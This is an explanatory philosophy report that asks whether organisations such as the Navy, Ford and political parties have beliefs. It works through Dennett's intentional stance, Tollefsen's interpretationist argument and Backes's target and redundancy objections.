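# Whether navies, corporations and parties have beliefs: the evidence from predicting their behaviour

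## How beliefs are read off behaviour

People routinely describe organisations as having beliefs. Newspapers report that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, believes interest rates should stay low, and lawyers argue in court about what a tobacco company knew. Philosophers who study collective intentionality, the mental states that groups seem to have, ask whether such statements are ever literally true. "Belief" is meant broadly here, roughly as taking something to be the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Belief in this sense requires no conscious reflection. Most adults, for example, believe they have heads but seldom think about it.

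Some philosophers argue that organisations have beliefs because we can often predict what a navy or a car maker will do by treating it as a rational agent. How well this method predicts organisations can be tested, but a good forecasting record would not settle the philosophical question of whether successful prediction is enough for belief. Both questions depend on how we infer beliefs from behaviour. The most influential account of this is by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed it for people, animals and machines.

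### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. A player who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions, assuming the machine works as designed. Dennett calls this the design stance, and it doesn't require knowing what the machine is made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though the prediction fails if the clock breaks.

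A player could also take the physical stance, which means ignoring the program and using the laws of physics to trace the electrical inputs through the circuits until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns ("nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in").

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from their design or physical makeup. A human opponent's best hope was to work out which move would be most rational, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the computer had. This is the intentional stance, which predicts what a system will do by assuming it is rational and asking what it ought to believe and want. Like prediction from design, it assumes that the machine is working properly,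 but it also assumes that the design is good enough for the machine to choose the best move. The prediction can therefore fail in more ways, because the program may have a weakness, the position may have no single best move, or the human may play too poorly to find it.

### The intentional strategy step by step

*True Believers* turns the intentional stance into a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
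2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it is for.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict the act that would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

All four steps depend on the rational-agent assumption, which is that a system acts to further its goals in light of what its situation gives it reason to believe. For example, if a mouse sees a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese, even without having studied mice in mazes.

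Dennett's rule for the second step is to ascribe to the system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. This gives slightly too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and it leaves out false ones. A false belief needs a special history, which usually consists largely of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because Jones told him so, while rightly believing that Jones is clever and did not intend to deceive him. For wants, we start with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the system believes is a means to them. We first assume that the system is ideally rational, then lower that assumption as the evidence requires.

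Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the agent had not heard, had not seen, or cared more about something else, and only much later question its rationality. The problem is that almost any act looks rational under some choice of beliefs and desires, so someone who may choose them after the event can explain any act without having predicted it. The method is informative only if the beliefs and desires are ascribed before the act, or if revising them afterwards counts against the explanation.

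The intentional stance also yields only coarse predictions. It will not give a stock trader's exact orders, but it may support a confident prediction that she will not buy utilities today. In a chess position with dozens of legal moves, it typically leaves about half a dozen worth considering. In Dennett's most ambitious example, which involves institutions, the US Secretary of State announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Although nothing like this has happened, we can predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet, that the Cabinet would support relieving the Secretary of his duties, and that editorials and readers' letters would follow. Dennett credits the intentional stance with these predictions, but some could as easily come from knowing how cabinets and newspapers normally work, which would make them design-stance predictions.

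### The lectern, and what prediction has to add

Something does not have beliefs just because attributing them to it predicts its behaviour accurately. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. A rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world, and wanted above all to stay there, would keep still. Attributing that belief and desire to the lectern therefore always predicts its behaviour correctly. If accurate prediction were enough, every stone would have beliefs too.

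The lectern does not qualify as a believer because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. Ascribing beliefs and desires to the chess computer does give us a new forecast, because in practice a player can anticipate its reply only by asking what the best move is. This contrast motivates the proviso that the intentional stance must add predictive power, meaning that it must let us make successful predictions that we could not have made without treating the system as a rational agent. The proviso matters a good deal for organisations. A forecast that a ministry will spend next year roughly what it spent this year may be excellent, but it rests on inertia, and nobody needs to mention the ministry's beliefs to make it.

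If something has beliefs only when attributing them gives us predictions we could not have had otherwise, we need to say who "we" are. A householder may find it useful to think that the thermostat believes the room is cold, but an engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing by it. Robert Nozick extended the point to people by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict every human movement from the motions of particles. From their point of view, it seems, humans would have no beliefs either. Whether something has beliefs would then depend on the intelligence of the observer.

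Dennett answers that Martians who predicted only people's physical movements would miss something objective. They might predict each finger movement and vocal cord vibration as a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they have overlooked a real regularity. He says anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

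### When a pattern is real

That answer needs an account of what makes a regularity "really there" when it is imperfect and some observers cannot see it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes one from the mathematics of randomness. His example is a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black. The eye sees five black squares. A printer then flips some of the dots at random. A sender can always transmit the picture by listing every dot in turn. This list, called the bit map, takes 900 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. The sender can also transmit the rule "ten black, ten white", followed by a list of the exceptions.

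The second message is shorter than the bit map when exceptions are few. If nine dots are wrong, ten bits are enough to give the position of each, so the exceptions take about 90 bits and the rule a little more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions individually would take 2,250 bits, more than the bit map, but an efficient code for the whole set takes only about 730. If half are wrong, even the best code saves nothing, and the squares can't be distinguished from noise. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The pattern of squares therefore still exists when a quarter of the dots are wrong.

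Dennett also puts it in terms of betting. Jones bets on the next dot with a simple rule and allows for many mistakes. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, works much harder at each calculation, and makes fewer mistakes. Both can get rich by betting, so both patterns are real. Jones's choice is common in science. Engineers use Newton's mechanics where Einstein's is more accurate, and economists treat traders as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, an oversimplification that Dennett says may be worth having despite a high error rate. Astrologers, by contrast, have made money by selling their patterns to others and never by betting on them.

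The reply to the Martians becomes clearer in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by one simple rule about how many of their neighbours are on. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. In principle, roughly ten trillion cells could be arranged into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict its next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes far less calculation, even though the first is infallible. So the advantage of the intentional stance is best understood as greater predictive power for a given amount of information and effort, and that advantage remains even for a cleverer observer.

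Dennett accepts an awkward consequence of the criterion, that it may not single out one set of beliefs. Two people may interpret a woman called Ella differently and predict her behaviour about equally well over the years, yet still disagree about whether she will kill herself. If neither interpretation can account for the other's successes, then on his view no deeper fact settles which beliefs are really hers. The same could be true of rival interpretations of a company or a government.

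### Evidence of belief, or belief itself

Suppose a system passes all these tests, so that its behaviour follows a real pattern and we can predict it better by treating the system as a rational agent. What we can conclude about its beliefs then depends on which of two interpretations of that predictive success we accept.

On the evidential reading, predictability is a sign of belief, as a fever is a sign of infection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* argues that because ascribing beliefs to groups helps explain and predict what they do, we have *prima facie* evidence that the ascriptions are not simply false. It concedes that false theories sometimes predict well too. Evidence of this kind can be strong, but further facts can still overturn it.

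On the constitutive reading, having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way, so the evidence does not point to anything further. Dennett says this outright in what he calls a "perverse claim", that reliable predictability by the intentional strategy is "all there is to being a true believer". To believe a particular proposition is for that belief to be part of the most predictive interpretation of one's behaviour. Dennett was more cautious ten years earlier in *Intentional Systems*, where he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs to it, and added that the definition leaves open whether such systems really have any.

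This report uses "interpretationism" for the constitutive view that to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable or interpretable from the intentional stance. Many writers say "interpretivism", and Dennett used "interpretationism" for a more relativist doctrine. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, states the view for groups and individuals alike: an entity has attitudes such as belief if and only if an idealised interpreter, who knows all the facts about its behaviour, would predict it successfully by ascribing them. For simplicity, he leaves out the proviso that ascribing attitudes must add predictive power. Without that proviso, the lectern would also count as having beliefs.

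The readings differ on a case from Christopher Peacocke, which Byrne discusses in *Interpretivism*. In it, a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a giant list of what a typical person would do in every circumstance. Nobody who meets the body notices anything odd. Peacocke holds that it has no beliefs. On the evidential reading he may well be right, in which case the behaviour was misleading evidence. A strict interpretationist has to either say that the body believes what it appears to believe or admit that some internal facts matter. Byrne thinks Peacocke's verdict is debatable.

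Byrne also finds a gap in the argument for the constitutive reading. Even if we can know by reflection alone that a subject believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would say so, that does not establish which side makes the other true. The interpreter might ascribe the belief because the subject already has it. So even a perfect match between predictability and belief would not show that predictability is what belief is. The dispute continues in *Belief*, where Mölder defends a constitutive role for interpretation against Krzysztof Posłajko. Posłajko holds that belief ascriptions can be true in an undemanding sense, although beliefs cause nothing and form no natural kind, and sees no need to make them depend on interpretation.

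### The functionalist alternative

The main rival to interpretationism is functionalism, the view that to have beliefs is to have internal states that play the causal roles of beliefs. Similarly, a hard drive is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the rest of the computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetism or lasers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causal roles that philosophers most often cite for belief. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. Beliefs combine to cause further beliefs that follow from them. A desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause an intention to act. A belief also causes the believer to assert it when nothing discourages sincerity.

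A functionalist can define a belief by what it does, without using the word "belief". In Strohmaier's illustration, to believe that it is raining is to have some state *x* that responds appropriately to evidence of rain and, together with other relevant states, leads to carrying an umbrella. A full theory would also replace those other states, such as the desire to stay dry, with variables. Functionalism leaves room for group belief because this definition doesn't mention neurons. If a corporation has a state that responds to evidence about a market and helps cause the corporation to enter it, that state is a candidate for a belief that there is profit to be made there.

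Functionalism differs from interpretationism in what it requires of a system's internal states. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains this with Dennett's example of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. The robot Ruth has internal processes that closely model Mary's, while the robot Sally produces the same actions by a quite different computation. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs. Before agreeing, a functionalist would want to know whether Sally has states with the right roles. Stich objects to Dennett's readiness to treat beliefs as useful fictions and to his emphasis on ideal rationality.

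The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Some philosophers combine them, and Dennett thinks that behaviour, if it is demanding enough, constrains the machinery that produces it. A simple thermostat could regulate a water tank or the speed of a train as well as a room. If it also had several ways of detecting cold, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its states would fit hardly any task but heating. But Dennett insists that finding a matching order inside the system would be a separate discovery from finding order in its behaviour. Here "functionalism" means the version that requires the inner states.

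### What kind of group

Only some kinds of group are serious candidates for belief. Left-handed people form a category, with a feature in common but no means of acting together. Dennett mentions the generalisation that Democrats tend to favour welfare programmes, but he sets it aside as a statistical average, in contrast to the rational coherence of one agent's beliefs and desires.

People in a crowd share a place and may move together. In John Searle's example, people scattered over a lawn run for shelter when it starts to rain, each for their own reasons. Actors in a play could make the same movements as a joint performance. An observer who saw only one run could not tell the two cases apart, but could do so by watching on a dry day, when only the actors would still run.

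An organisation's offices outlast the people who hold them. Its rules turn certain acts of members, such as a vote or a signature, into acts of the organisation, and its spokespersons announce what it thinks and intends. These announcements give a predictor unusually precise material, but they may also mislead, for a reason Dennett gives about individuals: language forces speakers to be more specific than the state of mind behind their words, and people who keep their word then have a reason to do exactly what they said.

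On the summative view, ascribing a belief to a navy, corporation or party is only an indirect way of ascribing it to some or all of its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to Anthony Quinton's "Social Objects" (1975). In its simplest version, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. This seems right for groups that are not organisations, such as left-handed people, but Margaret Gilbert has argued that it is not enough for organisations. Every member of a philosophy department might privately think that eating meat is wrong but hide it for fear of the others, and we would hardly say that the department believes it. A more complex version also requires the members' agreement to be common knowledge among them.

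Gilbert replies with an example of two committees in one company with the same members, one to write a dress code and one to assess the telephones. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress-code committee may well believe this too, but the telephone committee seems to have no view. Angelo Corlett has defended the simple version against such examples, but most theorists side with Gilbert.

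The summative view also faces divergence cases, in which a group seems to believe something that few or none of its members believe. For example, politicians under pressure from their constituents might vote to ban a medical procedure that none of them thinks should be illegal. An observer would probably conclude from the vote that the group believes the procedure should be illegal. A defender of the summative view can answer that the group only accepts this as a basis for action, without believing it.

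## The argument that the Navy and Ford have beliefs

Quinton and Gilbert disagree about what has to be true of the members for a group to believe something. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen (2002), in *Organizations as true believers*, started instead from what organisations do and how well outsiders can make sense of it. Her argument applies Dennett's account of belief to organisations:

1. To have beliefs is to be reliably interpretable or predictable from the intentional stance.
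2. Some organisations are reliably interpretable or predictable from the intentional stance.
3. Therefore, some organisations have beliefs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is interpretationism, and forecasting can test only the second. Kocourek writes in *Collective Belief and the Intentional Strategy* that, as far as he knows, Tollefsen was the first to apply Dennett's method to groups.

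The argument concerns only organisations, which Tollefsen (2025) describes in *Shaping the Institutional Mind* as highly structured groups that have a mechanism for making decisions and remain the same group when their members change. Her standard examples are firms, hospitals and universities.

### Gunfire and discounts

Tollefsen's Navy example concerns gunfire during a naval blockade. To explain the gunfire, we read the Navy's published rules of engagement, which Tollefsen says embody the Navy's rational point of view. The rules specify conditions under which the Navy will fire at anyone it believes to have hostile intent. We can then say that the Navy fired at a ship because those conditions held and it believed the ship had hostile intent.

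This explains shots that the Navy has already fired. To predict a shot, we would have to work out beforehand what the Navy believes about a ship, perhaps from the ship's course and its response to warnings. Someone who expects the Navy to follow its rules because navies are set up to do so is using the design stance. But "hostile intent" is a matter of judgement, and to anticipate that judgement we have to take the intentional stance and ask what a rational navy would conclude from its evidence.

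The other example is a prediction of how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices. If Ford is rational, it will act to maximise its profits. It wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it believes people are less likely to buy them while petrol is expensive. We can therefore predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles.

Austen Clark's "Beliefs and Desires Incorporated" (1994) is a forerunner of the Navy example. As Tollefsen summarises it, Clark argued that because we successfully explain what groups do by their beliefs and desires, we should stop thinking of such explanations as causal. On this view, ascribing a belief is more like reporting an official policy statement than identifying a hidden cause of behaviour. Tollefsen extended an account of individual belief to organisations, whereas Clark suggested that we think of individual people as corporate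 agents, whose beliefs resemble the positions a corporation announces.

Clark's suggestion fits the rules of engagement well, because they are official policy, but it fits the Navy's view of a particular ship less well. A policy of firing on hostile ships is not a belief that this ship is hostile, and the Navy may never announce that belief before it fires.

### The Ford prediction line by line

The Ford example is short, and it leaves out several assumptions that the prediction needs. Written out in full, it might run as follows:

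1. Petrol prices have risen, and Ford has noticed.
2. Ford wants to maximise its profits, and therefore to avoid losing money on its large vehicles.
3. Ford believes that people buy fewer large vehicles when petrol is expensive.
4. Ford believes that a discount would win back enough buyers to pay for itself.
5. Ford believes that nothing else it could do in time would work better.
6. Ford can carry out what it decides.
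7. So Ford will discount its large vehicles.

Line 2 states the goal, and line 3 states the belief that Tollefsen mentions. We can ascribe that belief without asking anyone at Ford, using Dennett's rule that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. A car maker with decades of sales figures has had every chance to learn how petrol prices affect demand. Lines 4 to 6 are linking assumptions needed to derive a particular act from the goal and the belief.

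Line 4 is the least certain. Suppose Ford makes a large vehicle for $40,000 and sells it for $45,000, and weekly sales at that price fall from 1,000 to 700 when petrol becomes expensive. Without a discount, Ford earns $5,000 on each of 700 vehicles, or $3.5 million a week. With a $1,000 discount, it earns $4,000 on each, so it must sell 875 to earn the same amount. The discount therefore raises profit only if it brings back more than 175 of the 300 lost buyers.

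The calculation changes if the vehicles are already on dealers' lots, because Ford has then spent the $40,000 either way. If the unsold vehicles would never find a buyer, Ford should compare only revenues, and the discount pays once it attracts 16 extra buyers. In practice most unsold vehicles would sell later, so the true figure lies between 16 and the earlier one. The same goal and the same belief about demand therefore support a confident prediction of discounts just after an unexpected price rise, when stocks are high, and a much weaker one a year later, when Ford has had time to build fewer large vehicles.

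To test the prediction, a forecaster has to say in advance how large a rise in petrol prices should trigger the discounts, how soon they should appear and how to measure them. The prediction fails if Ford leaves its prices alone or raises them. It also fails if Ford discounts its small cars just as heavily, because Ford's belief about large vehicles would then not explain the discounts. If Ford cuts production instead, the prediction is wrong, but lines 2 and 3 may still be true and the mistake may be in line 5. A forecaster could avoid that risk by predicting only that Ford will do something to limit its losses, but that prediction is so vague that hardly anything Ford did would count against it.

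Even a successful forecast might not need this reasoning about what Ford wants and believes. Someone who knew only that discounts had followed past rises in petrol prices could make the same prediction. Records of discounts can show how often the prediction comes true, but under the proviso about added predictive power, the reasoning must also predict better than that simple extrapolation.

### What an organisation must do to be interpretable

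Two examples can't show that organisations in general are interpretable. In her dissertation, *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), Tollefsen argues that organisations are interpretable because they have a rational point of view. On her account, an agent's own actions make sense from its rational point of view, the agent deliberates from it, and authority and responsibility attach to it.

At a car maker's pricing meeting, for example, the executives ask what the company should do, given its costs, commitments and forecasts. One of them might want to buy a cheap truck, but that is no reason for the company to discount trucks. Their decision binds employees who had no part in it, and the company is responsible for the result. People running for shelter from the rain have no such common standpoint, although each has a good reason to run.

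A rational point of view is hard to observe from outside. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), give three standards that are easier to apply. An agent's attitudes must fit the facts, they must fit one another, and its actions must fit its attitudes. List and Pettit illustrate agency with a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. If we knock a cylinder over and the robot picks it up again, we can say that it noticed the cylinder was lying down, wanted it upright and acted accordingly. An agent has to meet the standards reliably under normal conditions, but not every time. The robot can still be an agent if bad lighting sometimes misleads it about where a cylinder is, or if it sometimes knocks one off the table while trying to right it.

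An organisation can fail to meet each standard. A car maker that kept planning for cheap petrol long after prices had doubled would have attitudes that didn't fit the facts. If its finance department budgeted for a collapse in truck sales while its factories prepared for a boom, its attitudes wouldn't fit one another. And if everyone in the company accepted that discounts were necessary but no one introduced them, its actions wouldn't fit its attitudes.

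In a large organisation, the first standard depends heavily on how information travels. Tollefsen quotes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which concluded that the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". The FBI had no effective way to capture or share what its people had learned. An interpreter who assumed the FBI knew everything in its agents' files would have predicted precautions it never took.

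The standards also exclude some groups that look predictable. We could predict much of what humanity does by supposing that it intends to heat the planet, but humanity also closes coal plants, which makes little sense if it has that intention. Humanity fails the standards because of this conflict. Checking for such conflicts is useful because someone who looks only at the successful forecasts can find an intention behind almost any trend.

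Tollefsen (2015), in *Groups as Agents*, adds the philosopher Donald Davidson's requirement that an agent must produce speech we can interpret. Navies and companies meet it because they publish rules and accounts, but humanity as a whole doesn't because it issues no statements. If the requirement applied to every agent, it would also exclude the mouse whose route to the cheese we can easily predict, so an interpretationist who agrees with Dennett that animals have beliefs can't apply it to everything.

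Speech can also be intelligible without being honest. The Brown and Williamson tobacco company denied for decades that it knew smoking was harmful and addictive. Several thousand pages of its documents, sent anonymously to a researcher in San Francisco in 1994, showed that it had known for more than thirty years. An interpreter can make sense of the denials by supposing that the company knew the truth and wanted to protect its business. Taking the denials at face value would not explain why the company tried to hide scientific evidence.

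### Without a brain or feelings

Much of the argument's appeal is that it avoids two objections to group belief. Many people's first objection is that a company has no brain. Another is that it has no feelings, which matters if the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen was right that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. Neither objection applies if belief is a matter of being interpretable, because Ford then needs only to behave in ways that make sense in light of beliefs and desires.

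On Tollefsen's view, attitudes are dispositions of the whole system, here the whole organisation, so we don't have to find a state inside Ford that plays the causal role of a belief. In *Groups as Agents* she rejects functionalism partly because we ascribe mental states without knowing how a system works inside. That is a fair description of how people ascribe beliefs, but a weaker argument about what beliefs are. People recognised water long before they knew its chemical composition, which still turned out to matter to what water is.

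The argument also explains why courts, historians and economists ascribe attitudes to organisations. California law, for example, requires warnings about chemicals "known to the State of California" to cause cancer. Tollefsen argues that if all such statements were false, we would still need to explain why they are so useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that journalists, lawyers and social scientists would constantly be spreading falsehoods. But a statement about a company's beliefs might be true because of what its executives think. These points therefore count against treating such statements as mere metaphor, though they don't show that the company itself has beliefs.

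The argument relies mostly on interpretationism, its first premise. A critic who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject that premise, and this dispute has little to do with organisations. Critics who accept interpretationism attack the second premise. They object that forecasts about Ford either are really forecasts about its executives or add nothing to those.

### Later versions of the argument

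Later interpretationists have tried to say more about which facts settle what an organisation believes. *Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello 2020) builds on the version of interpretationism that David Lewis began and Robbie Williams developed. Lewis asked which beliefs and desires would make the best overall sense of an agent, given all the facts about it. Brouwer and colleagues apply this approach to organisations because they think the relevant facts include much more than what is in the members' minds.

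They reject List and Pettit's thesis that a group's attitudes depend entirely on what its members contribute. One counterexample, which they take from the philosopher Brian Epstein, is a company whose shareholders have one vote per share. Suppose Ann owns 60 per cent of the shares and favours a merger, while Bob owns 25 per cent, Carol owns 15 per cent, and both oppose it, so the company decides to merge. If Ann had sold a quarter of her shares to Bob before the vote, the company would have decided against the merger by 55 per cent to 45, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

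List and Pettit can answer that the shareholders are disposed to count votes by shares, so there is still a difference in the members. Epstein's other example is harder to answer this way. The board of Boston's transport authority can set fares only after the parliamentarian, an official who isn't on the board, has gavelled it into session. So whether the members' agreement counts as a decision depends on an outsider's act, which they may not know about. We could save the thesis by counting the parliamentarian as a member, but the authority can presumably decide for itself who sits on its board.

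In another case, a company hires a law firm to respond to its legal troubles, and the firm takes a position too technical for anyone at the company to understand. Brouwer and colleagues hold that the position is the company's own. This seems right for prediction, since the way to find out how the company will act in court is to read the firm's brief. It is less clear that the company believes the position. A private client who signs whatever a lawyer drafts has authorised a position, but most people wouldn't say the client therefore believes it.

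In *An Operational Definition of Institutional Beliefs*, Wang, Graf and Werner want a definition that experimenters can use. They use the term "institutional beliefs" for beliefs whose content institutions largely shape, such as beliefs about intellectual property, trade policy or traffic rules. They ascribe these beliefs primarily to groups, because the beliefs respond to problems that only groups face, such as choosing a trade policy for a whole industry. An individual can hold an institutional belief secondarily, when acting as a member of the group.

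Their test for a believer requires added predictive power. They argue that the Navy passes because anyone who considered only individual commanders would miss the procedures that limit what each commander can decide, and the state's wider strategy behind them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which forecasts do better, and they don't compare any in this example. A forecaster could also treat the procedures as something each commander knows and takes into account.

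To make group beliefs testable, Wang and colleagues require that ascribing one should involve interpreting what some members do or making testable predictions about it. They combine this with revealed preference theory, which economists use to infer what people want from what they choose. Experimenters can then treat the choices individuals make as members as evidence of what the group believes, which makes it possible to show that a claim about the group's beliefs is wrong. But because the evidence consists of individual choices, experimenters also have to show that the group's belief predicts those choices better than the individuals' own beliefs do.

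Interpretationists disagree about whether to look inside the organisation. In Tollefsen's examples, we predict what an organisation will do without examining its internal processes, much as we predict what people will do without examining their brains. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) keeps interpretationism but argues that our main evidence about an organisation's attitudes should be what its members believe and intend as they take part in those processes. This should make the ascriptions more accurate, but it loses some of the simplicity that made the Ford example attractive and brings the theory closer to functionalism.

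Kocourek accepts the method but draws a weaker conclusion. He imagines a government in which some ministers are certain that an attack is coming and the others are certain that it isn't. They compromise on a moderate increase in military spending, so the government acts as if it believed an attack was somewhat probable, though no minister thinks so. In another case, criminals learn that the chief of police has found out about them. They say that the police know, and they reasonably expect the police to act, although hardly any officers have heard of the crime. Kocourek thinks it makes sense to treat such groups as if they had mental states, but that they don't have them in the sense that people do. He can accept all of Tollefsen's successful forecasts and still reject her conclusion, because he doesn't accept that being predictable in this way is all there is to belief.

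Tollefsen herself has since offered an explanation of the forecasts that doesn't depend on organisations having minds. She draws on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, who argues that when we ascribe attitudes to people we also shape them. If someone tells a friend that she intends to go to the gym, the friend can hold her to it, which makes her more likely to go. Organisations respond to expectations too. When the tobacco company Philip Morris began to present itself as a responsible corporation in 1999, it gave its employees and the public a new standard to judge it by.

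Her main example is a prosecution of the Bank of New England for failing to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. As she describes the case, three tellers each cashed a cheque below that limit for the same customer, and together the cheques exceeded it. Their supervisor knew the reporting rule but did not know about the transactions. No employee knew that the bank had to file a report, yet the court held that the bank had the combined knowledge of its employees.

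The bank filed no report, so someone trying to predict its behaviour at the time would have done better to suppose that it didn't know. The court's ascription of knowledge made banks behave more like organisations that know such things, which made later ascriptions of the same knowledge more accurate. How an organisation became predictable makes no difference to a strict interpretationist, but it matters a good deal to someone who treats predictability only as evidence of belief, because outside pressure on employees might produce the same pattern. Tollefsen allows that the ascriptions may regulate only the minds and behaviour of individuals.

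## Whether the organisation or its members are being predicted

Tollefsen allows that ascribing knowledge to a bank may only regulate the people who work there. If so, forecasts about organisations may also be only about people. Someone who predicts that Ford will discount its large vehicles may be predicting only what a few executives will do. In 2021 the philosopher Marvin Backes developed this suspicion into two objections to Tollefsen's argument. He grants interpretationism, so a better defence of that view would not answer either objection.

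His target objection is that we predict the behaviour of the organisation's operative members, such as senior officers or executives, and never interpret the organisation itself. His redundancy objection is that even if we could interpret the organisation, doing so would add no predictive power, because we have to interpret the members first.

### The car and its driver

Backes asks us to imagine driving behind another car. We can predict that it will stop at red lights, go when they turn green, speed up on a clear road and slow down in traffic. We don't conclude from this that the car has beliefs, because we know we are predicting its driver.

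He generalises from this that if we reliably predict one system, but a distinct system is responsible for what it does, we are really predicting the responsible system. By "responsible" he means that one system causes the other's behaviour, though he is open to other readings. Senior officers decide when the Navy fires and executives decide what Ford charges, so on this view we are really predicting them. Tollefsen's forecasts then show only that officers and executives have beliefs, which everyone already accepted.

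Backes thinks this account only has to be as plausible as Tollefsen's. Both sides accept that individuals have minds, and anyone who wants to add the minds of organisations should show that we need them.

The comparison works best for organisations with someone in charge. A reviewer of Backes's paper asked about groups without leaders, such as a collective that decides everything by consensus. Backes answers that we probably can't predict what such a group will decide if we know little about what its members want and believe, and that if we know a lot, we may just be predicting the members. This seems right for many small groups. We can predict that a housing cooperative will mend a leaking roof, but we are probably assuming that its residents want to stay dry.

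### Neurons as drivers

Backes's condition may rule out too much. A woman's neurons cause everything she does. If causing a system's behaviour were enough to make something the real target of our predictions, then in predicting the woman we would really be predicting her neurons, and she would have no better claim to beliefs than the car.

One possible solution is to require that the two systems be distinct. This would exempt the woman, because her neurons are part of her, while still covering the car, because the driver is not part of it. But it would also exempt Ford, because executives are part of Ford, at least as we normally speak.

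Backes could instead require that the system responsible be something we can interpret as a rational agent, a condition that drivers and executives meet but single neurons don't. I think this is closer to what he has in mind, since he describes us as interpreting the officers from the intentional stance. But it makes a system's beliefs depend on what its parts are like, and it is hard to see why an interpretationist should accept that. In Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment, tiny aliens pilot tiny spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles, and a person gradually comes to be made of them. Her behaviour doesn't change, so an interpretationist should say that her beliefs don't either, even though intelligent agents now cause everything she does.

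The driver believes the light is red, and that belief explains why the car stops. But when the woman walks to the bank, no alien has any view about where the bank is, so nothing the aliens believe explains her route in the way that her own belief does. This suggests a narrower condition, that we are really predicting the members when the beliefs that explain the organisation's behaviour are held by the members themselves.

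On that version, the target objection still counts against the Ford example, because Ford's executives presumably believe that expensive petrol puts people off large vehicles, and they price the vehicles accordingly. The objection would fail for an organisation whose behaviour made sense only given a belief that none of its members held.

### A body controlled from Mars

Peacocke's "Martian marionette", a brainless body that a computer controls using a list of typical human responses, is a more extreme case of outside control than the car. Only some of its features matter for organisations.

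Distance isn't one of them. Suppose a surgeon moved a woman's brain to Mars and connected it to her body by radio. Leaving aside the delay, she would go on thinking as before, and the beliefs that explained her body's movements would still be hers.

A Martian operator could replace the computer and use the body to visit Earth. The body walks to a museum because the operator wants to see the paintings and believes that they are there. It seems right to say that the operator is the believer, just as the driver is. But the operator's job might instead be to imitate an ordinary human. We might then predict that the body will go to a café because it believes lunch is ready, when the operator has no interest in lunch and is only working out what a hungry human would do. We predict correctly by ascribing a belief and a desire that the operator doesn't have, but few people would say that the body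 therefore has them.

This imitation case raises a difficulty for Tollefsen, because executives are to some extent like the operator. At a pricing meeting they ask what a profit-seeking car maker would do, whatever they want for themselves. If an operator can make a body behave as if it had wants of its own, executives might be able to make a company behave that way too.

In Peacocke's own version, a computer takes the place of the operator. Backes's condition would assign the beliefs to the computer rather than the body, but looking up entries in a list hardly seems like thinking either.

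Some companies do resemble the marionette. A shell company may have one director, who signs whatever the parent company sends. To predict what the shell will do, we have to find out what the parent wants, and we learn nothing by studying the shell. Ford's decisions, by contrast, come out of its own meetings, budgets and forecasts. *The free will of corporations* (2014) responds to critics who say that corporations can't be moral agents because outside forces control them. It argues that some corporations act from their own "actional springs", roughly the attitudes from which an agent acts. That answers the worry about outside control, but Backes's executives are inside the company, so he can agree that no outsider controls Ford and still say that the actional springs belong to the executives.

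### Predicting Ford without knowing any manager

The redundancy objection relies on the proviso that the intentional stance must add predictive power. Backes argues that we can't reliably predict a group without assuming something about what at least some of its members believe and want. Once we have done that, he argues, we can predict what the members will do, and we learn nothing further by interpreting the group. He compares groups to Dennett's lectern. The comparison is loose, because on his account we have to interpret some of a group's members to predict it reliably, while we can predict that a lectern will stay put without interpreting anything.

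An obvious reply is that most people who expect Ford to offer discounts couldn't name one of its managers. They know what Ford makes, what petrol costs and that companies like profits, so it is hard to see how their forecast could depend on interpreting people they know nothing about.

Backes can answer that a forecaster doesn't need to know any particular manager. It is enough to assume that whoever sets the prices understands the market and wants Ford to make money. We predict what the car in front will do in the same way, by making assumptions about a driver we have never met. So a forecast can depend on assumptions about the managers even if the forecaster doesn't know them.

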